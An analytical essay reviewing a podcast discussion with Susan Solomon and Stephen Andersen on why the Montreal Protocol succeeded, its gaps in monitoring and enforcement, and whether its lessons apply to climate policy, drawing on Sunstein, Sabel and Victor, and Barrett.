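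This answers the objection only in part. Solomon called the group "highly, highly influential", and a government without its own experts would have found the group's advice hard to dispute. Still, governments don't always follow the panel's advice. In November 2026, they agreed on a funding package a little over half the panel's lowest estimate of what developing countries needed.

The panel's optimism about replacements also seems to have been largely justified. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and Andersen could recall hardly any uses without a substitute. The more serious drawback was that some replacements, especially HFCs, turned out to be a climate problem.

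### What drove the agreement

Solomon and Andersen emphasised different causes. Solomon thought that "without people understanding the whole thing, nothing happens", and that satellite images of the ozone hole created the political will. Andersen agreed, but said that industry was in some ways quicker than policymakers to grasp the science. Companies that used CFCs had relied on assurances from DuPont and others that the chemicals were safe. When the ozone hole appeared, they panicked and rushed to find alternatives. Andersen added that environmental groups were active in very few of the industry projects.

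Andersen's best examples of industry leadership come from after the treaty was signed. At a conference in January 1988, AT&T announced that a solvent made from orange and lemon peel could clean half of its electronics at least as well as CFC-113 did. At the same conference, carmakers began working on how to recycle the refrigerant from car air conditioners, and Andersen said they had the technology within a year. These examples don't explain why governments signed the treaty, but they help explain why governments could tighten it so soon.

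Another of Andersen's stories supports Solomon because the pressure came from the public, although the story mentions no campaign group. A schoolteacher in Massachusetts and her class wrote to McDonald's to ask why it was destroying the ozone layer. The company surveyed its customers, including children, found that they cared, and stopped using foam packaging made with CFCs. The American food packaging industry then agreed to stop using CFCs in foam within a year.

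The ozone hole's influence on the 1987 negotiations is harder to judge. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention before the discovery was published, so they were already working on the problem. Andersen recalled that scientists told the negotiators to hold off, because the hole might have some other explanation. Countries signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research aircraft were still collecting the strongest evidence that chlorine caused the hole.

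The treaty text fits this account. It does not mention Antarctica, and it describes the limits as "precautionary measures" against emissions that "can" deplete ozone. A 50% cut would also have been a mild response to a continent-sized hole if the negotiators had been sure that CFCs caused it. The hole probably made the talks more urgent without determining the terms. It probably mattered more in 1990, when the cause was much better established and governments agreed to eliminate whole groups of chemicals.

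### Did the substitutes come first?

One common explanation for the treaty's success is that companies already had substitutes and gave up little by agreeing to it. This fits a prediction from game theory that countries reach such agreements only when the costs are low. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the explanation by counting patents on CFC substitutes before and after 1987. Patents on chemicals might have been increasing anyway, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with molecules with similar uses but no connection to ozone.

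Patents and scientific articles on the substitutes rose after the treaty relative to the comparison group. Dugoua concluded that the post-Montreal regime triggered almost all of the science and innovation on the substitutes. Each round of limits encouraged research that lowered the cost of meeting the next round.

This is good evidence that the treaty stimulated innovation, but patents don't show exactly when companies first knew of a possible substitute. A company might know of a promising molecule for years and develop it only once a treaty guaranteed customers. Counting molecules also misses changes such as no-clean soldering, which replaced a chemical with a better process.

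The older explanation does fit aerosols, for which hydrocarbon propellants already existed. Existing technology therefore helped make the first cuts cheap, while the later phase-outs depended much more on technology the treaty had encouraged.

### From ozone to climate

By the mid-2000s Andersen worried that governments were becoming complacent. Under the 1992 schedule, developed countries could keep using some HCFCs until 2030. HCFCs, like CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and Andersen thought governments would do more if they knew how much the treaty had already done for the climate. He put together a team that was led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and included Mack McFarland of DuPont.

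The team published its results in 2007. According to Perry's summary, the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and had delayed the effects of climate change by 7 to 12 years. Andersen said this was more than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could have achieved even if every country had joined and met its targets.

A large effect is plausible because, over the second half of the 20th century, ozone-depleting substances had about a third of the warming influence of carbon dioxide, according to a 2020 update by a UN panel, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*. But ozone loss itself has a cooling effect, which offsets some of the warming. The review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* notes that climate models reproduce this cooling poorly,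 so estimates of the warming avoided are uncertain.

Governments sped up the HCFC phase-out in the same year, and Andersen called this a "tremendous victory" for the study. The timing is consistent with his claim, but he co-wrote the study, and the timing alone cannot show how much the study affected the decision.

Two years later the team turned to HFCs, which do not harm ozone and had replaced about 15% of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone treaty had helped create the problem of HFCs, and the same industries used them. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which reduces their use in stages.

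According to the same review of climate interactions, HFCs would have added 0.28 to 0.44 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100 without the amendment, and should add about 0.04 degrees with it. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees avoided. The Ozone Secretariat's figure of up to one degree also includes the benefits of more efficient cooling equipment.

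The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reported that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 are not yet bound by it.

### Where control is incomplete

Countries report their own production and consumption, but scientists can check the reports against atmospheric measurements. They can calculate emissions of a gas by measuring how much of it is in the air and estimating natural losses from its lifetime. CFC-11 has a 50-year lifetime, so the amount in the atmosphere should fall by roughly 2% a year if nobody emits any, and somewhat more slowly while old foams and equipment leak.

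In 2018 scientists reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed after 2012. Part of the cause was new emissions from eastern China, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. These emissions probably came from new production, which violated the treaty's ban. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public. The episode showed that atmospheric monitoring can catch cheating, though in this case it took several years.

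In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020), Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara warned that unexpected emissions of several CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFCs were undermining the treaty. Solomon did not mention this to Perry a year later, and the episode makes control of these chemicals sound more complete than it was.

Feedstock emissions are harder to stop because they are legal. The 1987 treaty had no exemption for feedstocks, but the London amendment added one by excluding chemicals "entirely used as feedstock" from the definition of production. The exemption was based on the assumptions that factories would release only 0.5% of the amount produced and that feedstock use would decline. Both assumptions were wrong. Reimann and colleagues put typical emissions at 3.6% of production, about seven times the assumed rate. Feedstock use grew by 163% between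 2000 and 2024, according to their study, as quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

If emissions continue at this rate, they could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts full recovery at around 2073 instead of 2066. These dates seem to refer to when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level, so they aren't comparable with the 2040 date, which is for ozone itself outside the polar regions.

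The forecast for chlorine and bromine had already slipped from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in 2022. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes this to feedstocks, leaks from old equipment, unexpected emissions and changes in the models. Some of the delay therefore reflects better estimates rather than more pollution.

Feedstock emissions also warm the climate. By mid-century they could be equivalent to about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the University of Bristol. That is about 3% of the annual saving that Velders's team calculated, but comparable to France's annual carbon dioxide emissions.

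When governments met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed another gap, between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and atmospheric measurements of the gas. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The governments asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on measurements. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. More stations would make it easier to trace unexplained emissions to their source.

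Governments at the meeting also agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported before the talks ended. The Ozone Secretariat described the package as adequate. If TEAP's estimate is more accurate, developing countries will have to delay some of their plans for replacing HCFCs and HFCs or find the money elsewhere.

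## Whether the lessons apply to climate change and other global risks

In the last half hour of the episode, Perry asked what people could learn from the ozone story about climate change and other catastrophic risks. Solomon offered a test for which environmental problems get solved, and Andersen described a method for solving them.

### Solomon's three conditions

Solomon tells students that success depends on whether a problem is personal, is perceptible, and has practical solutions. Ozone loss was personal because it causes skin cancer. Satellite images made it perceptible, and engineers like those on Andersen's panel found practical solutions. Solomon's 2024 book *Solvable* applies the same test to other problems, including smog and lead.

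In 2021 Solomon thought climate change had nearly met the first two conditions, because floods and fires had just hit so many places. The remaining obstacle was the belief that solutions cost too much. She thought this belief was increasingly wrong for electricity, since new solar and onshore wind plants were already cheaper than new coal or gas plants.

The history of ozone fits the test only loosely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half in the 1970s. That was years before anyone saw a hole on a map, so the harm did not have to be perceptible in Solomon's sense. Sunstein attributes the drop to skin cancer being easy to picture and spray cans being easy to give up. But most Europeans, who had the same reasons to act, were fairly indifferent, and their governments settled for voluntary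 codes under pressure from industry. Solomon's conditions probably help, but they don't reliably predict who will act.

The third condition also depends partly on policy. Most research on CFC substitutes came after governments had signed the treaty, so a problem without practical solutions today may get them once companies expect a ban.

### Andersen's proposals

Andersen's main lesson was that good engineers will find a solution if their goals coincide with protecting the environment. He said that anyone who brings such people together "can't help but be successful". That claim is too strong, because the engineers on his panel worked under legal deadlines that governments kept tightening.

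Andersen wanted to use existing institutions because climate change is urgent. He would add nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that also depletes ozone, to the Montreal Protocol. For methane, he suggested either expanding the Protocol or creating a new treaty designed by people from the Protocol.

Andersen wanted to stop these gases at the source, as the Protocol did with CFCs. This is easiest when the source is a factory, but most human-caused nitrous oxide comes from fertilised soil, and much of the methane comes from cattle, rice fields and landfills. Governments could limit fertiliser production instead, but farmers need fertiliser to grow food. The approach suits nitrous oxide from chemical plants and methane from gas wells much better.

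In *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (2026), Durwood Zaelke, who founded the institute where Andersen works, calls cutting carbon dioxide a marathon and cutting short-lived pollutants a sprint. He argues that the Protocol has shown how to act quickly on some of those pollutants. Methane counts as short-lived because it lasts only about a decade in the air, whereas nitrous oxide lasts more than a century.

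The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also recommended separate agreements for individual gases and sectors. He thought HFCs and two other kinds of industrial gas would be easier to control under a treaty like the Montreal Protocol than under the Kyoto Protocol, which grouped all greenhouse gases together. Governments did this for HFCs in 2016, and HFC production has since begun to fall. This is the best evidence that Andersen's approach can work for a climate problem, though HFCs came from industries the Montreal Protocol already regulated.

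### A technology panel for the climate

Both guests had tried for years to get the climate convention to set up a technology panel like the Protocol's TEAP. Solomon said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a similar science panel but no real equivalent on technology. The convention's Technology Executive Committee, created in 2010, mainly gives governments policy advice, whereas TEAP assesses replacements for each use.

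Andersen suggested instead that industries form their own "shadow" panels. He said this was almost happening in Europe, where the EU was phasing down HFCs sector by sector. The EU would approve a sector's plan if its companies agreed on one that delivered their share of the cuts, and would impose its own plan if they disagreed. An industry that doesn't face the threat of an imposed plan has much less reason to propose cuts.

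The IPCC has had trouble even scheduling its existing reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the next set. At an online meeting in December, they agreed a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

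The dispute is about whether to finish all three main reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of progress, or to spread them over 2028 and 2029. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four remaining options. The report on cutting emissions, the closest of the three to TEAP's work, comes last in every option, and its earliest date, September 2028, is after the technical phase of the review ends in June. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's text fixed how often reviews take place, so governments didn't have to negotiate a schedule each time. A technology panel would not end the IPCC's deadlock, because governments could argue about its deadlines too.

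Solomon hoped more broadly that the world had reached a turning point, but the record since then is mixed. In 2022 the United States passed large subsidies for clean energy and electric cars, and the EU followed with measures of its own. Congress cut back many of the American subsidies in 2025.

### An unusually good bargain

Solomon and Andersen acknowledged that climate change is harder to solve than ozone depletion. People can throw away a can of deodorant, Solomon said, but replacing power plants and other infrastructure means giving up very expensive investments. Andersen thought that coal and oil companies had behaved "orders of magnitude worse" than the CFC industry, and for longer. He thought the thousands of organisations now demanding climate action, far more than ever campaigned on ozone, partly made up for this.

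Sunstein argues that the basic bargain was different too. He cites an EPA estimate from the time of the treaty, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. An estimate that Sunstein considers among the most careful put the American cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $325 billion, and prominent analyses found that the country would gain much less than it spent. The Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to seek strong controls on CFCs. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

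Game theory helps explain the difference. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* countries, including itself. If *b* < *c* < *n* × *b*, every country loses by acting alone, but all gain if all act. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Legal Planet's *Climate change ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) describes both ozone and climate this way. Sunstein disagrees about ozone, because *b* was far larger than *c* for the United States.

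The United States still needed the treaty. The EPA expected that without controls the ozone layer would lose 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If only the United States made cuts, the loss would still reach 10.4% by 2050 and 49% by 2100, because emissions elsewhere would keep growing. With the treaty, the loss would be under 2% at both dates. Some other countries had less to gain, because the skin cancer risk from ozone loss falls mainly on light-skinned people. Developing countries wanted payment before they would make cuts.

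The benefit figures are much less certain than they look because they put a money value on skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. Sunstein also concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. His argument rests on officials' belief that the benefits were much larger than the costs, and a study by the President's economic advisers did help settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

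Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures based on a 1997 Canadian study, including 20.6 million skin cancers avoided by 2060. This may be the source of the 20 million that Solomon remembered, but she gave that figure for the United States alone.

### Did anyone know the costs?

Charles Sabel, a law professor, and David Victor, a political scientist, think accounts like this make the problem look too easy. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, they write that in 1987 governments did not agree on how large the risk was, which substitutes would be feasible and when, or even whether a 50% cut was the right goal. In Barbera and Sabel's interview *Fixing the Climate* (2023), Sabel adds that experts expected to find working substitutes for only about half of the products.

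According to Sabel and Victor, the treaty succeeded because its committees found out what was possible, one sector at a time. Asthma inhalers are their clearest example. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country, and allowed inhalers to keep using CFCs while there was no safe alternative. Once companies had invented several alternatives, it gave notice of a ban. This benefited firms that had invested in new inhalers, while the firms that had waited risked losing their market.

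Sabel and Victor call this kind of threat a "penalty default", an outcome bad enough that companies would rather help find a better one. They see the same approach in California's car emission rules. The state sets demanding future standards and offers to adjust them as it learns what is feasible. Companies have reason to share what they know, because a competitor might otherwise shape the rules. Andersen describes European HFC controls as working in much the same way.

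This does not refute Sunstein, because the EPA's figures would still have favoured American action even if the agency had underestimated the costs tenfold. But the estimate was for the original treaty, which only halved CFC use. Eliminating the chemicals meant replacing them in inhalers, aircraft and other difficult uses, where the committees' work mattered much more. Sunstein therefore better explains why the United States wanted the first treaty, while Sabel and Victor better explain how countries went so much further.

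Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, welcomes much of Sabel and Victor's argument but finds it worrying that the Montreal Protocol is their main example. One reason for doubt is that climate negotiators have had the Protocol as a model since the early 1990s, with little effect on emissions. Sabel and Victor reply that the negotiators copied the global framework but left out the committees. Sabel acknowledges that removing carbon from the economy is "vastly more complex" than protecting the ozone layer.

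### Ozone and climate compared

| Feature | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Satellite images of a hole, and a clear link to skin cancer | Heatwaves, floods and fires, which also occur naturally |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Coal, oil and gas companies, farms, and many state-owned firms |
| Substitutes | Ready for spray cans in 1987, found later for nearly everything else | Cheap for electricity, much harder for steel, cement and farming |
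| Trade leverage | A ban on trade in a few chemicals and products containing them | Would have to cover goods made using fossil fuels, which is most goods |
| Detecting cheating | Air measurements can reveal undeclared production | Natural sources obscure carbon dioxide emissions, but fuel use is hard to hide |

The industries differ in more than the number of producers. Andersen counted 240 separate sectors that used ozone-depleting substances, so CFCs had many users with something to lose. But Barrett points out that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements. DuPont also earned most of its money from other chemicals. A coal company has no such advantage in making solar panels, and a ban on coal would end its main business. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, criticised Sunstein for underestimating how many more activities cause climate change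 than ozone depletion, and therefore how many more measures are needed to address it.

Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol and complied with it. Members never had to impose them, because the threat was enough. China, for example, had recently invested in factories to make the chemicals, Sabel says, but joined because it otherwise could not have exported refrigerators to rich countries.

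A similar threat would be harder to make over carbon. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't inspect a steel beam and tell how much coal went into making it. The ozone negotiators planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea when experts found it impractical. Since January 2026, the EU has applied a narrower measure, a charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods based on the carbon emitted in making them.

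The Kyoto Protocol had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its next limit, so it could cancel out the penalty by demanding a looser one.

Better detection would do little for climate policy without enforceable limits. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and is not legally required to meet it.

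### What so few cases can show

Ozone depletion and climate change differ on all five features, and nearly every difference makes climate change harder to solve, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered most. Barrett calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable" but also says that the problem looks easy only in hindsight and that the treaty's design made a huge difference.

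HFCs, a third case, warm the climate as carbon dioxide does, and their harm doesn't show up in satellite images the way the ozone hole did. Yet governments agreed to limit them, probably because HFCs had few producers, substitutes were available, and a treaty with trade rules already existed. This suggests that visible harm matters less than Solomon's test implies, at least once the institutions exist. The case doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to the industry's structure and how much to the treaty.

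Sabel and Victor add other cases, including California's car rules and European water policy, but they chose these cases because they were successes. To find out how often their method works, they would also need to study cases where governments tried it and failed.

The episode has very little on other catastrophic risks. Perry raised them several times, but each time the guests talked about climate change or the environment in general. He mentioned the award's earlier winners only when introducing the prize. He credited the two honoured for their work on smallpox with helping to save roughly 200 million lives, but did not compare their work with the ozone campaign.

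Solomon's test would be a poor guide to some of these risks. She used to tell people that the climate problem would become perceptible with time, which makes sense for a harm that grows over decades. But a nuclear war could do most of its damage before anyone could learn from it.
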